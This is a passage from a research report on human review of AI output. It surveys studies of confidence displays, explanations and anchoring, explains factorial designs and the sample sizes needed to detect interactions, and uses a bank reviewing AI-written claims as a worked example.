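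Explanations can do better when readers can test them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right by design. Students who saw only the answers accepted 63% of the right ones and corrected 28% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the AI's explanations accepted 89% and corrected 48%. Those who instead saw the answers with the AI's probability for each option accepted 55% and corrected 35%. The AI had often given its wrong answers very high probabilities.

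The results probably differ because readers can check a logical argument from what is on the page, but can check an explanation of a trivia answer only if they already know the facts. Each group had only 20 students, and the pattern did not hold in a companion study with visual puzzles, where verbal explanations had the lowest rate of corrected errors, though the difference was not significant. For the bank, an explanation that gives the page and line of the accounts is useful, but a paragraph on why 12% growth is plausible may only make the claim easier to believe.

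### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A single confidence level for a 30-claim report does little to help a reviewer find three errors. Designers can also show confidence for smaller parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing confidence. They asked 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed them fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

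| Marking | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a source link | Searched the web | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Words | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

None of the markings improved accuracy, and two had unwelcome effects. With shaded words, people accepted more right answers (89% compared with 83%) but also more wrong ones (57% compared with 52%). Their estimated ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed (d′ was about 1.0 compared with 0.9), but they needed more suspicion before rejecting an answer. With the diagram of reasoning steps, people opened fewer sources. They seem to have treated the scores as if the answer had already been checked, although the scores came from the same model that gave it.

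The study compares three realistic designs, but it cannot show that how fine-grained the displays were caused the differences it found, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from the probability of each word as the model wrote it, while the other two came from asking the model to state its confidence. A diagram also looks very different from a shaded sentence.

Word probabilities can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. A model may split probability between "rose" and "increased", which state the same fact, then assign high probability to a wrong "12%". Shading low-probability words would draw the analyst's eye to the verb rather than the wrong figure.

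### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers compared

Shaded words had a different effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which compared three changes to AI advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose good or bad advice at random. One group saw plain advice, a second saw it with a standing reminder to verify the information, a third saw it with uncertain words in pink or red, and a fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer.

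These results are for the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The d′ values are calculated from the group rates.

| Version of the advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Rejected helpful advice | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

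Highlighting made people reject more advice of both kinds. That is close to a pure change in threshold, in the opposite direction to the one Villavicencio and colleagues found. Their participants could look things up and had not committed to an answer first, which may matter, but nobody has tested why the results differ. An organisation that adds highlighting cannot assume it will make reviewers more careful.

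The disclaimer seems the best of the three. It was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of following helpful advice to following unhelpful advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. But the p-value was 0.04, in a table of 36 such comparisons with no correction for multiple testing. Even if none of the changes worked, one or two results that strong would be unsurprising. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve that ratio on the bean-counting task. The general warning tested by Vicente and Matute was just as inconsistent, helping in one experiment but not in the next.

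Leaving out the final answer forced people to pause and think, but on the bean task it also cut the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. The time people spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, almost doubled. Some apparently decided that the sum was not worth doing. The method would suit the bank's numerical claims only where a missed error is expensive.

### When the reviewer is sure of herself

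Self-confidence affects whether people take advice. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 master's students to solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, students adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36% when it was 5.

Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42% (confidence interval 25% to 55%). If the adoption rate starts at 82%, or odds of about 4.5 to 1, one extra point lowers the odds to 2.6 to 1, which is a rate of 72%.

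Among equally wrong students, the more confident ones were less likely to accept a correction. The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so the result isn't only due to correct students justifiably keeping their answers. But it was small and exploratory, and the study didn't manipulate students' confidence, so a third factor such as stubbornness could explain both their confidence and their resistance to correction.

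A reviewer's confidence can be tested in the same way as the AI's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7, with a calibration error of 0.20, so their confidence was a useful but rough signal. The bank could ask its analyst how sure she is of each decision and compare her answers with the planted errors she missed. If she is usually less sure when she is wrong, rechecking her least confident approvals would catch more errors with little extra work.

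When reviewers are asked how confident they are matters, because a rating given after they have seen the AI's confidence partly reflects the AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed the AI's and stayed raised after the AI was no longer involved. Feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

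Advice can also raise people's confidence when it shouldn't. On the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the AI than after choosing correctly. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, an explanation raised average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 while accuracy stayed at about 49%. If the bank wants to use reviewers' self-confidence as a sign of possible error, it should record it before they see the AI's answer, tag and explanation. Recording it again afterwards would show how much it changed.

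### When people resist a confident AI

People do not always defer to a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true or lies. A fictitious lie detector rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. Some were told that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were correct at those rates.

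The higher the detector's confidence that someone had lied, the further people's answers were from its verdict. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as people rejecting confident accusations, and suggest that people assume honesty by default and see drawbacks to calling someone a liar.

Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the detector and always answered +25 would produce a similar one. Her answer would be 30 points from a weak accusation of −5 and 70 points from a strong one of −45, but 20 points from a verdict of truth at either +5 or +45. The study also found that the gap grew with the strength of the accusation but not with the strength of the verdict of truth. People may therefore have leaned towards "true" throughout, without reacting against the detector's confidence. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed each person's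 own answer from before she saw the verdict. The average participant also did not overturn the accurate detector's accusations. She moved them 17 points towards "true", from about 25 points below the midpoint.

When people adjusted the accurate detector's verdicts, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Self-confidence seems to have contributed, since participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts.

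A bank's AI also makes accusations, for example that a company has hidden a loss. An analyst who readily accepts "90% sure" about a growth figure may dismiss the same confidence level on an accusation, particularly if she knows the client. The bank should therefore include some correct accusations with high stated confidence in its tests, and count how often analysts wrongly flag them as errors.

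## Estimating the joint effect of several influences

When a manager tells an analyst to check the figures and she then reads "revenue rose by 12%, high confidence", she faces an anchor (the 12%), a confidence tag and a narrow scope all at once. Most experiments on review have measured one such influence at a time, so a bank that wants to know how many errors its whole review process lets through might take the effect of each influence from a different study and add them up.

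The sum of these two effects would mean very little. Braz and colleagues measured the effect of scope on engineers who read code with no AI answer on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's answer influenced pathologists who all had the same instructions. The tasks and starting levels of accuracy differed, and each experiment held constant the influence that the other measured.

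Adding the two effects could give the wrong total even if both studies came from the same office, because both influences may make analysts miss some of the same errors. Suppose analysts catch 60 of 100 errors under good conditions. They miss 15 of those 60 if they see the AI's figure first, and 20 if the scope of their review leaves out many of the errors the AI makes. If the 15 and the 20 are all different errors, analysts who face both influences will miss 35 of the 60 and catch 25. If the 15 are all among the 20, they will miss only 20 and catch 40.

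They could also catch fewer than 25. An analyst who sees a wrong figure first may still reject it because a note elsewhere contradicts it. An analyst with a narrow scope may still reject it because she worked out her own figure first. An analyst facing both influences has neither the note nor her own figure to alert her. Two separate experiments can't show which of these outcomes occurs, because neither includes a group that faces both influences.

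### Testing every combination

A factorial design randomly assigns reviewers to groups, one for each combination of the influences. An anchor and a scope instruction, each present or absent, make four groups. The catch rates here are invented. They match the example above and add a result for the two influences together.

| | Scope fits the errors | Scope fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| AI's figure hidden at first | 60% | 40% |
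| AI's figure shown first | 45% | 30% |

The design also needs fewer reviewers, because each one counts towards both comparisons. With 100 analysts in each group, the bank can compare 200 who saw the AI's figure first with 200 who didn't, and 200 who had a good scope with 200 who had a bad one. Two separate experiments with groups of 200 would need 800 people and still leave the bottom right-hand cell empty.

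The number of groups doubles with each added influence, so five influences need 32 groups and six need 64. Researchers can reduce this number by testing a chosen subset of the combinations, which is called a fractional factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial with this design, ENACT, in which 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff saw feedback from national clinical audits. The researchers varied six features of the feedback, such as whether it included a patient's voice, and used 32 of the 64 combinations. They wanted to screen out features that clearly had no effect before testing the rest in hospitals.

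Leaving out combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. Suppose the bank tests an anchor, a bad scope and a confidence tag in only four of the eight possible groups: one with all three, and three with one each. The tag then appears only when the anchor and the bad scope are both present or both absent. If catch rates are lower in the groups with the tag, the bank cannot determine from these four groups whether the tag is responsible or the anchor and the bad scope do extra harm in combination.

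ENACT's larger design limited this problem because its main effects and two-way interactions were mixed up only with more complicated interactions, which are usually small. Its three-way interactions, however, were mixed up with one another. Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. According to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025), a resolution V design keeps main effects and two-way interactions separate from each other. For five influences, this takes 16 well-chosen combinations out of the 32 possible.

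### One set of results on three scales

An interaction is the amount by which a joint effect differs from what the separate effects predict. The prediction depends on how the bank expresses the effects.

| Scale | Anchor alone | Bad scope alone | Predicted catch rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −15 | −20 | 25% |
| Ratio of catch rates | × 0.75 | × 0.67 | 30% |
| Log-odds | −0.61 | −0.81 | 26.7% |

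The first prediction is 60 − 15 − 20, and the second is 60 × 0.75 × 0.67. The third uses the odds of a catch, which are 1.5 (60 to 40) under good conditions, 0.82 with the anchor alone and 0.67 with the bad scope alone. Adding changes in log-odds is the same as multiplying changes in odds, so the predicted odds are 0.82 × 0.67 ÷ 1.5 = 0.36, a catch rate of 26.7%.

The actual catch rate with both influences is 30%. The interaction is 5 percentage points on the additive scale, 0.16 on the log-odds scale, and zero on the ratio scale. All three are correct descriptions of the same four rates. On the ratio scale, the prediction also depends on whether one counts catches or misses. The anchor multiplies the miss rate by 1.375 and the bad scope multiplies it by 1.5, which together predict a miss rate of 82.5% and a catch rate of 17.5%. Log-odds give the same prediction whether one counts catches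 or misses.

Percentage points suit questions about consequences. If the bank's reports contain 1,000 errors a year, reviewers under both influences miss 300 more than they would under good conditions, while adding the separate effects would have predicted 350 more. The managers who bear the losses need to know the number of missed errors, which they can't get from a ratio or a log-odds value without further calculation.

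Ratios are suited to testing whether two influences act at separate steps. To catch an error, an analyst has to reach the right passage and then recognise the problem. If a bad scope reduces only her chance of reaching the passage, and an anchor reduces only her chance of recognising the error once she is there, the two effects multiply. Pharmacologists use a similar rule, Bliss independence, to predict the combined effect of two drugs that act separately. A rival rule, Loewe additivity, treats one drug as if it were a dose of the other, so pharmacology has no single definition of "no interaction" either. A result that matches the multiplied prediction is consistent with the two-step account but doesn't prove it, because other patterns of overlap could also produce 30%.

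Log-odds are useful for prediction when catch rates differ widely across reviewers and errors. An anchor can't take 15 points off a catch rate of 10%, so adding percentage-point effects can easily give a negative rate. Predictions made in log-odds always convert back to rates between 0% and 100%. An influence's effect may still not be constant in log-odds, so the bank has to check.

Some interactions appear on all of these scales. If showing the AI's figure first lowered the catch rate under a good scope and raised it under a bad one, no change of scale could make the two effects equal. When the effects differ only in size, a researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the catch rate in every cell, so that readers can calculate the effects on the other scales.

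### Money, AI advice and "I don't know"

A recent series of experiments shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Three of the five experiments crossed access to the AI's advice with payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

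They had predicted that access to AI would blunt the effect of the money. In the second of these three experiments, which had 843 participants, people declined to answer at these rates:

| | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 41% |
| AI available | 2% | 8% |

Payment raised the rate by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. The difference was not significant, and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that money and AI acted largely independently. However, payment multiplied the rate by 1.3 without AI and by about 4 with it, and raised the log-odds by 0.39 and 1.45 respectively. Depending on the scale, the same data can therefore be read as showing that AI slightly weakened the effect of money or greatly strengthened it.

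The ratio for the AI group is imprecise because the paper rounds one of the figures behind it to 2%. But the pattern was similar in the next experiment, which showed the AI's advice automatically: the rate rose from 35% to 39% without AI and from 1% to 7% with it. The percentage-point change is the right measure of how many more people would admit ignorance if paid, and it supports the paper's conclusion. The fourfold increase is more informative about whether people with AI respond to incentives at all. On either measure, payment fell far short of undoing the effect of AI, since 8% is much lower than 32%.

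The results for accuracy depend less on the scale. Payment left the share of right answers almost unchanged without AI, at 28% and 27%, but raised it from 11% to 16% with AI. People asked for the AI's wrong advice less often when errors cost them money. In the first of the three experiments, however, payment improved accuracy both with and without AI, and there was no significant interaction.

### A model that allows for reviewers and claims

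Four averages ignore the fact that some analysts are better than others and some errors are easier to spot. A logistic model takes both into account. For a given analyst and a given wrong claim:

log-odds of a catch = b₀ + b₁ × anchor + b₂ × scope + b₃ × anchor × scope + reviewer + claim

"Anchor" is 1 if the analyst saw the AI's figure first and 0 if not, and "scope" is 1 if the instruction fitted badly and 0 if it fitted well. The "reviewer" term is positive for analysts who catch more errors than average, and the "claim" term is positive for errors that are easier to catch than average. The model treats both terms as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how widely each varies.

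For the four catch rates in the bank's example, b₀ is 0.41, b₁ is −0.61, b₂ is −0.81 and b₃ is 0.16. Adding all four gives −0.85, which converts back to a catch rate of 30%. With this coding, b₁ is the effect of the anchor when the scope fits well, though people often misread it as the average effect. When the scope fits badly, the effect of the anchor is b₁ + b₃, or −0.44.

How much the influences reduce the share of errors an analyst catches depends on the reviewer term. An analyst whose term is 1 catches 80% of typical errors under good conditions and 54% with both influences present. An analyst whose term is −1 goes from 36% to 14%. In the model, both have the same loss in log-odds, but the better analyst loses about 26 percentage points and the weaker one about 22.

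For the same reason, a typical analyst's catch rate differs slightly from the team's average. If the combined variation across analysts and claims has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, a typical rate of 60% corresponds to a team average of about 58%, and a typical rate of 30% to about 33%. The bank should have the software calculate a probability for each analyst and claim and then average those probabilities, because converting the coefficients directly would give the wrong total.

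This version of the model includes only wrong claims, so it can't show whether an influence changed sensitivity or the flagging threshold. With correct claims added, the bank could use the z conversion from signal detection in place of log-odds:

z(share flagged) = −c + d′ × w

Setting w to ½ for a wrong claim and −½ for a correct one reproduces the earlier formulas for catches and false alarms. The bank can then let both c and d′ depend on the anchor, the scope and their interaction. It might find, for instance, that an anchor raises the threshold under any scope but reduces sensitivity only when the scope fits badly.

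An anchor may also affect some analysts more than others. The model can include a separate anchor effect for each analyst, but estimating how much these effects vary requires many judgements from each analyst.

### Why an interaction needs a larger sample

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) why an experiment that can detect an influence will often be far too small to detect an interaction. His argument uses only the formula for the variance of an average. Suppose N analysts are split equally among the four groups, and their measured catch rates have standard deviation σ in each group.

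To estimate the average effect of the anchor, the bank compares two averages of N ÷ 2 analysts each:

variance = σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ² ÷ N, so the standard error is 2σ ÷ √N

To estimate the interaction in percentage points, it subtracts the anchor's effect under one scope from its effect under the other. That calculation uses all four group averages, each based on only N ÷ 4 analysts:

variance = 4 × σ² ÷ (N/4) = 16σ² ÷ N, so the standard error is 4σ ÷ √N

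The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

The half-size assumption is a judgement about what is typical. It fits an anchor whose harm is 15 points under one scope and 25 under the other, which gives an average of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the harm were 10 and 30 points, the interaction would be as large as the average effect, and detecting it would take four times the sample needed for the average effect. If the harm were zero under one scope and 40 points under the other, the same sample would be enough for both. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled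 trials* gives figures for clinical trials that follow the same pattern. With an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction twice that size takes 664 people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 10,624.

In the bank's example, the anchor lowers the catch rate by 15 points under the good scope and 10 under the bad one. The average effect is 12.5 points and the interaction is 5. The interaction is therefore 0.4 times the average effect, slightly less than Gelman assumes, and estimating it takes 25 times the sample. Suppose the analysts' measured catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. That requires about 45 analysts for the anchor's average effect and about 1,130 for the interaction.

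An experiment that is too small also tends to exaggerate the interactions it detects. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that the interactions that reach significance in such a study will, on average, appear more than three times their true size.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a case closer to what a bank might do after a pilot. If a two-group experiment with 100 people has measured an effect, a four-group experiment to show that some change reduces that effect by 70% needs 800 people for the same chance of success. Many published interactions come from much smaller studies, partly because researchers often claim an interaction when one group shows a significant effect and another does not, without testing the difference between the two effects. Vicente and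 Matute made the same kind of mistake in their conclusion about their warning.

Loconte and colleagues tested their interactions directly, but one result was fragile. Their experiment crossed a lie detector's overall accuracy, its confidence in each verdict and whether the verdict was "truth" or "lie". The three-way interaction was significant among the 373 people in the main analysis, fewer than the planned 454. It was no longer significant when the researchers restored the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. The researchers suggest that attention matters, which may be right, but a very small effect near the threshold of significance could also appear and vanish by chance.

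### Twenty judgements from one person

A test in which 40 analysts each judge 20 wrong claims produces 800 judgements, but it contains less information than 800 judgements from 800 analysts. A careful analyst will do well on most of her 20 claims and a careless one badly, so each further answer partly repeats what the earlier ones showed. If any two judgements by the same analyst have a correlation of ρ, the variance of her average over m judgements is:

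variance = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In this formula, σ² is the variance of a single judgement. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

If analysts catch about half of the errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then ρ is 0.1² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.04, which seems negligible.

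| Test | Judgements | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 analysts, 20 errors each | 800 | 1.76 | 455 |
| 40 analysts, 40 errors each | 1,600 | 2.56 | 625 |
| 80 analysts, 20 errors each | 1,600 | 1.76 | 909 |

Recruiting more analysts helps much more than giving the same analysts more claims. Forty analysts could not provide more than 1,000 independent judgements, however many claims each one reviewed.

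The penalty applies when each analyst works under only one condition. If she works under both, comparing her results between them removes the influence of her general ability. The bank can do this without giving anyone contradictory instructions by assigning each analyst to one scope and having the software hide the AI's figure on a random half of her claims. It can then estimate the anchor's effect for each analyst and calculate the interaction as the difference between the two scope groups' average estimates. With 20 errors per analyst, about 600 analysts would be enough to detect the 5-point interaction, compared with 1,130 if both influences varied only between analysts. The figure of 600 assumes that the anchor affects all analysts equally, and the bank would need more if the effect varied.

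Claims raise a similar problem. If every analyst sees the same few errors, adding analysts makes the estimate more precise for those errors, but we learn little about others. The code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues had 150 participants but only two planted flaws, and the effect of the security instruction differed between them. The claim term in the model widens the margin of error to allow for this, and only a larger and more varied set of planted errors will narrow it.

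### Three influences in one annotation experiment

The largest factorial experiment on reviewing AI output described in this report is by Beck and colleagues, who had 2,784 people check staged AI readings of emissions tables. The researchers varied three factors in a 2×2×2 design with eight groups: whether the AI's first three readings were all right or all wrong, whether anyone who flagged a reading also had to type the correct value, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a £0.75 bonus. Everyone saw ten tables. The researchers measured performance on the last seven readings, of which four were wrong and three were right.

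Three wrong readings at the start made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Participants may have judged each table afresh, or three examples may not have been enough to change the opinions of AI they already held. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found something similar when it varied the order in which people saw better and worse performance from a model. Participants' later agreement with the model was between 61% and 63% in all three groups. However, Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Early impressions may therefore matter in some tasks.

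The bonus had no meaningful effect either. Only one person in ten could win it, and errors that depend on knowing the annotation rules are hard to spot regardless of motivation. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for every right answer and charged for every wrong one, which may explain why their incentives had more effect.

People who had to type the correct value flagged fewer readings, both wrong and right. They seem to have raised their threshold for flagging because it took more work than approving. A bank may create the same incentive if it requires analysts to explain each flag but not each approval. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the readings are right and another correct the ones the first group flags.

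The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the preprint, accuracy was slightly higher when people had to type corrections (68% compared with 66%), and Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the same figures. But accuracy was unchanged in the preprint's regression analysis, which adjusts for personal characteristics and time spent. The abstract of the version that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 reports only that people who had to type a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

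Accuracy could rise even if people caught fewer errors, but only if false alarms fell sharply. With four wrong readings and three right ones, accuracy is (4 × catch rate + 3 × share of right readings approved) ÷ 7. If the catch rate fell by 3 points and accuracy still rose by 2, the false-alarm rate must have fallen by almost 9 points. For an organisation that uses reviewers to catch errors, the fall in the catch rate matters more than a 2-point change in accuracy in either direction.

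Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, some participants had completed a seemingly unrelated six-question survey. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong readings and were more accurate overall, and the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent.

This is weaker evidence than the experimental results. The researchers had survey answers for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their scores. The sceptics also wrongly flagged more correct readings. Because more than half of the scored readings were wrong, flagging readily helped in this test, but it could lower accuracy in an office where few claims are wrong.

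The study offers only limited evidence on the joint effect of the three influences. The researchers fitted models with all the interactions between them and report that this made no meaningful difference to the main results, but this doesn't show that every interaction was close to zero. If participants' catch rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible with only four errors each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a two-way interaction of about 5 points and a three-way interaction of about 11. It would probably have detected large interactions but could have missed smaller ones, even with a sample this large.

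Large interactions were also unlikely with these three influences, since two of them had no detectable effect by themselves. Everyone saw an AI reading for every table, so the experiment had no group without an anchor. It therefore cannot show whether the extra typing would do more or less harm when people have already formed their own view.

### The combinations nobody has tested

Researchers have crossed several pairs of factors: AI advice with time pressure, source labels with the direction of the error, and stated confidence with how well it matches correctness. No published experiment appears to have crossed an anchor, a scope instruction and stated confidence, although many reviewers see all three on the same screen.

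*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes fairly close to estimating a joint effect. In ten experiments, people rated whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, and the researchers varied whether an AI assistant gave them search results, selected evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Versions that included verdicts and confidence scores led people to over-rely on the assistant, while search results and evidence alone did not. The experiments varied both an anchor and confidence, but everyone had the same fact-checking task, so they can't show how either would combine with a narrower or broader scope.

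*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) combined three influences in a game: whether players saw the AI's confidence, the order of easy and hard rounds, and whether the AI was well or poorly trained. But the groups who saw different displays and orders had only five or eight people each, so the study could detect only a very large interaction.

To run the missing experiment, the bank could assign the scope instruction by analyst and have the software vary the AI's figure and the confidence tag from claim to claim. Even then, with 20 errors per analyst, it would need about 2,400 analysts to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point three-way interaction, so several organisations would probably have to pool their reviewers.

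Measuring only the joint effect takes far fewer analysts, because it requires just two groups, one with neither influence and one with both. In the bank's example, the catch rate falls from 60% in the first group to 30% in the second. Under the same assumptions as before, 24 analysts, 12 in each group, would be enough to estimate that 30-point loss to within about 13 points either way. The bank could not tell how much of the loss came from the anchor, the scope or their combination, but it would know roughly how many more errors its analysts miss because of its current screen and instructions.

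## Using the estimate to judge and change a review process

To judge its review process, the bank needs to convert the joint effect into the number of errors that reach its loan officers. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 claims and 10% of them are wrong. The analysts have a false-alarm rate of 10%. Their catch rate is 60% under good conditions and 30% when the scope fits badly and the AI's figure is shown first, as in the earlier factorial example.

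| | No review | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Errors that survive | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Claims approved | 1,000 | 880 | 850 |
| Share of approved claims that are wrong | 10% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, the last row is:

share of approved claims that are wrong = e(1 − H) ÷ [e(1 − H) + (1 − e)(1 − F)]

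The current screen and instructions therefore let through 30 more errors per 1,000 claims than good conditions would. They also make the flags less useful, because only 30 of 120 are genuine, compared with 60 of 150 under good conditions. These figures assume that someone resolves every flag correctly. If a tenth of the false alarms led someone to replace a correct figure with a wrong one, the review would add nine errors.

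The bank can also use the table to compare improving review with improving the AI system. A system that got 4% of claims wrong would leave 40 errors without review, as many as the present system leaves with good review.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose two analysts each catch 60% of 100 errors, and their misses are independent. The first would miss 40 errors, and the second would miss 40% of those, leaving 16.

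But suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each analyst catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each analyst still catches 60% overall. Together, the two analysts miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so 25 errors get past both. The second analyst catches 15 more errors instead of 24. If the bank counts a claim as flagged when either analyst flags it, and their false alarms are independent, false alarms will rise from 90 to 171.

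Showing both analysts the same AI answer can make an error hard for both to catch. Hiding the answer would make them less likely to miss the same errors, but would not remove the problem. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide independently still tend to rely on similar information.

There is some evidence that reviewers are becoming more alike in scientific peer review. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an AI model to extract criticisms from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On average, two reviews of the same paper shared 12.0% of the criticisms in the shorter list at the 2026 conference and 21.3% at the 2027 conference. Reviews contained slightly more criticisms in 2027, but a third review added 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage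 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper.

These results are observational, so they do not show that AI caused the change. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev did not measure whether the criticisms were right, so some of the increase could come from reviewers finding the same real problems more often.

AI assistance does not always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training shared more errors than those who had it while diagnosing. In the second experiment, AI help with earlier cases reduced the errors that novices shared when they later worked alone. The bank therefore has to measure how much its own analysts' errors overlap.

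A review process could also use a different AI system as the second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate as systems were added.

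Several AI reviewers may give less varied reviews than several people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of AI reviews of scientific papers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviews. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, so a person and an AI may make a better pair than two people or two AIs.

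### Giving the AI's assessment to one of two reviewers

A bank with two analysts per report can show them different information. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans (2026) argues that a journal can sometimes do best by giving an AI's assessment of a manuscript to only one of two reviewers. If both see it, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate related areas and share its blind spots. Giving it to only one provides the editor with one assisted review and one independent investigation.

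The following invented example shows when this works. The AI's assessment lists 50 of 100 errors. A reviewer who doesn't see the assessment catches half of the listed errors and half of the unlisted ones. A reviewer who sees it catches 90% of the listed errors but only 30% of the unlisted ones, because the list narrows her search. Within each group of errors, one reviewer's misses are independent of another's.

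| Who sees the assessment | Listed errors missed by both | Other errors missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Both reviewers | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| One reviewer | 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 |

This result depends on the assessment narrowing the reviewers' search. If reviewers who saw the assessment still caught 50% of the other errors, 13 errors would remain when both reviewers saw it and 15 when only one did.

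Gans adds two practical complications. Some reviewers already use private AI tools that make similar errors, so a reviewer who does not receive the official assessment may not be independent. Holding the assessment back until the reviews are in does not fully solve the problem, because reviewers who know what it will cover may investigate something else. For example, an analyst who knows that software will later check the arithmetic may reasonably skip that check, which is a problem only if the software misses arithmetic errors.

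Gans also suggests that journals can compare policies without knowing each manuscript's true quality, by randomly varying who receives the assessment and measuring how much the reviewers disagree. The bank could do the same with ordinary reports, and plant some errors to find out whether analysts who agree are catching the same errors or missing the same ones.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

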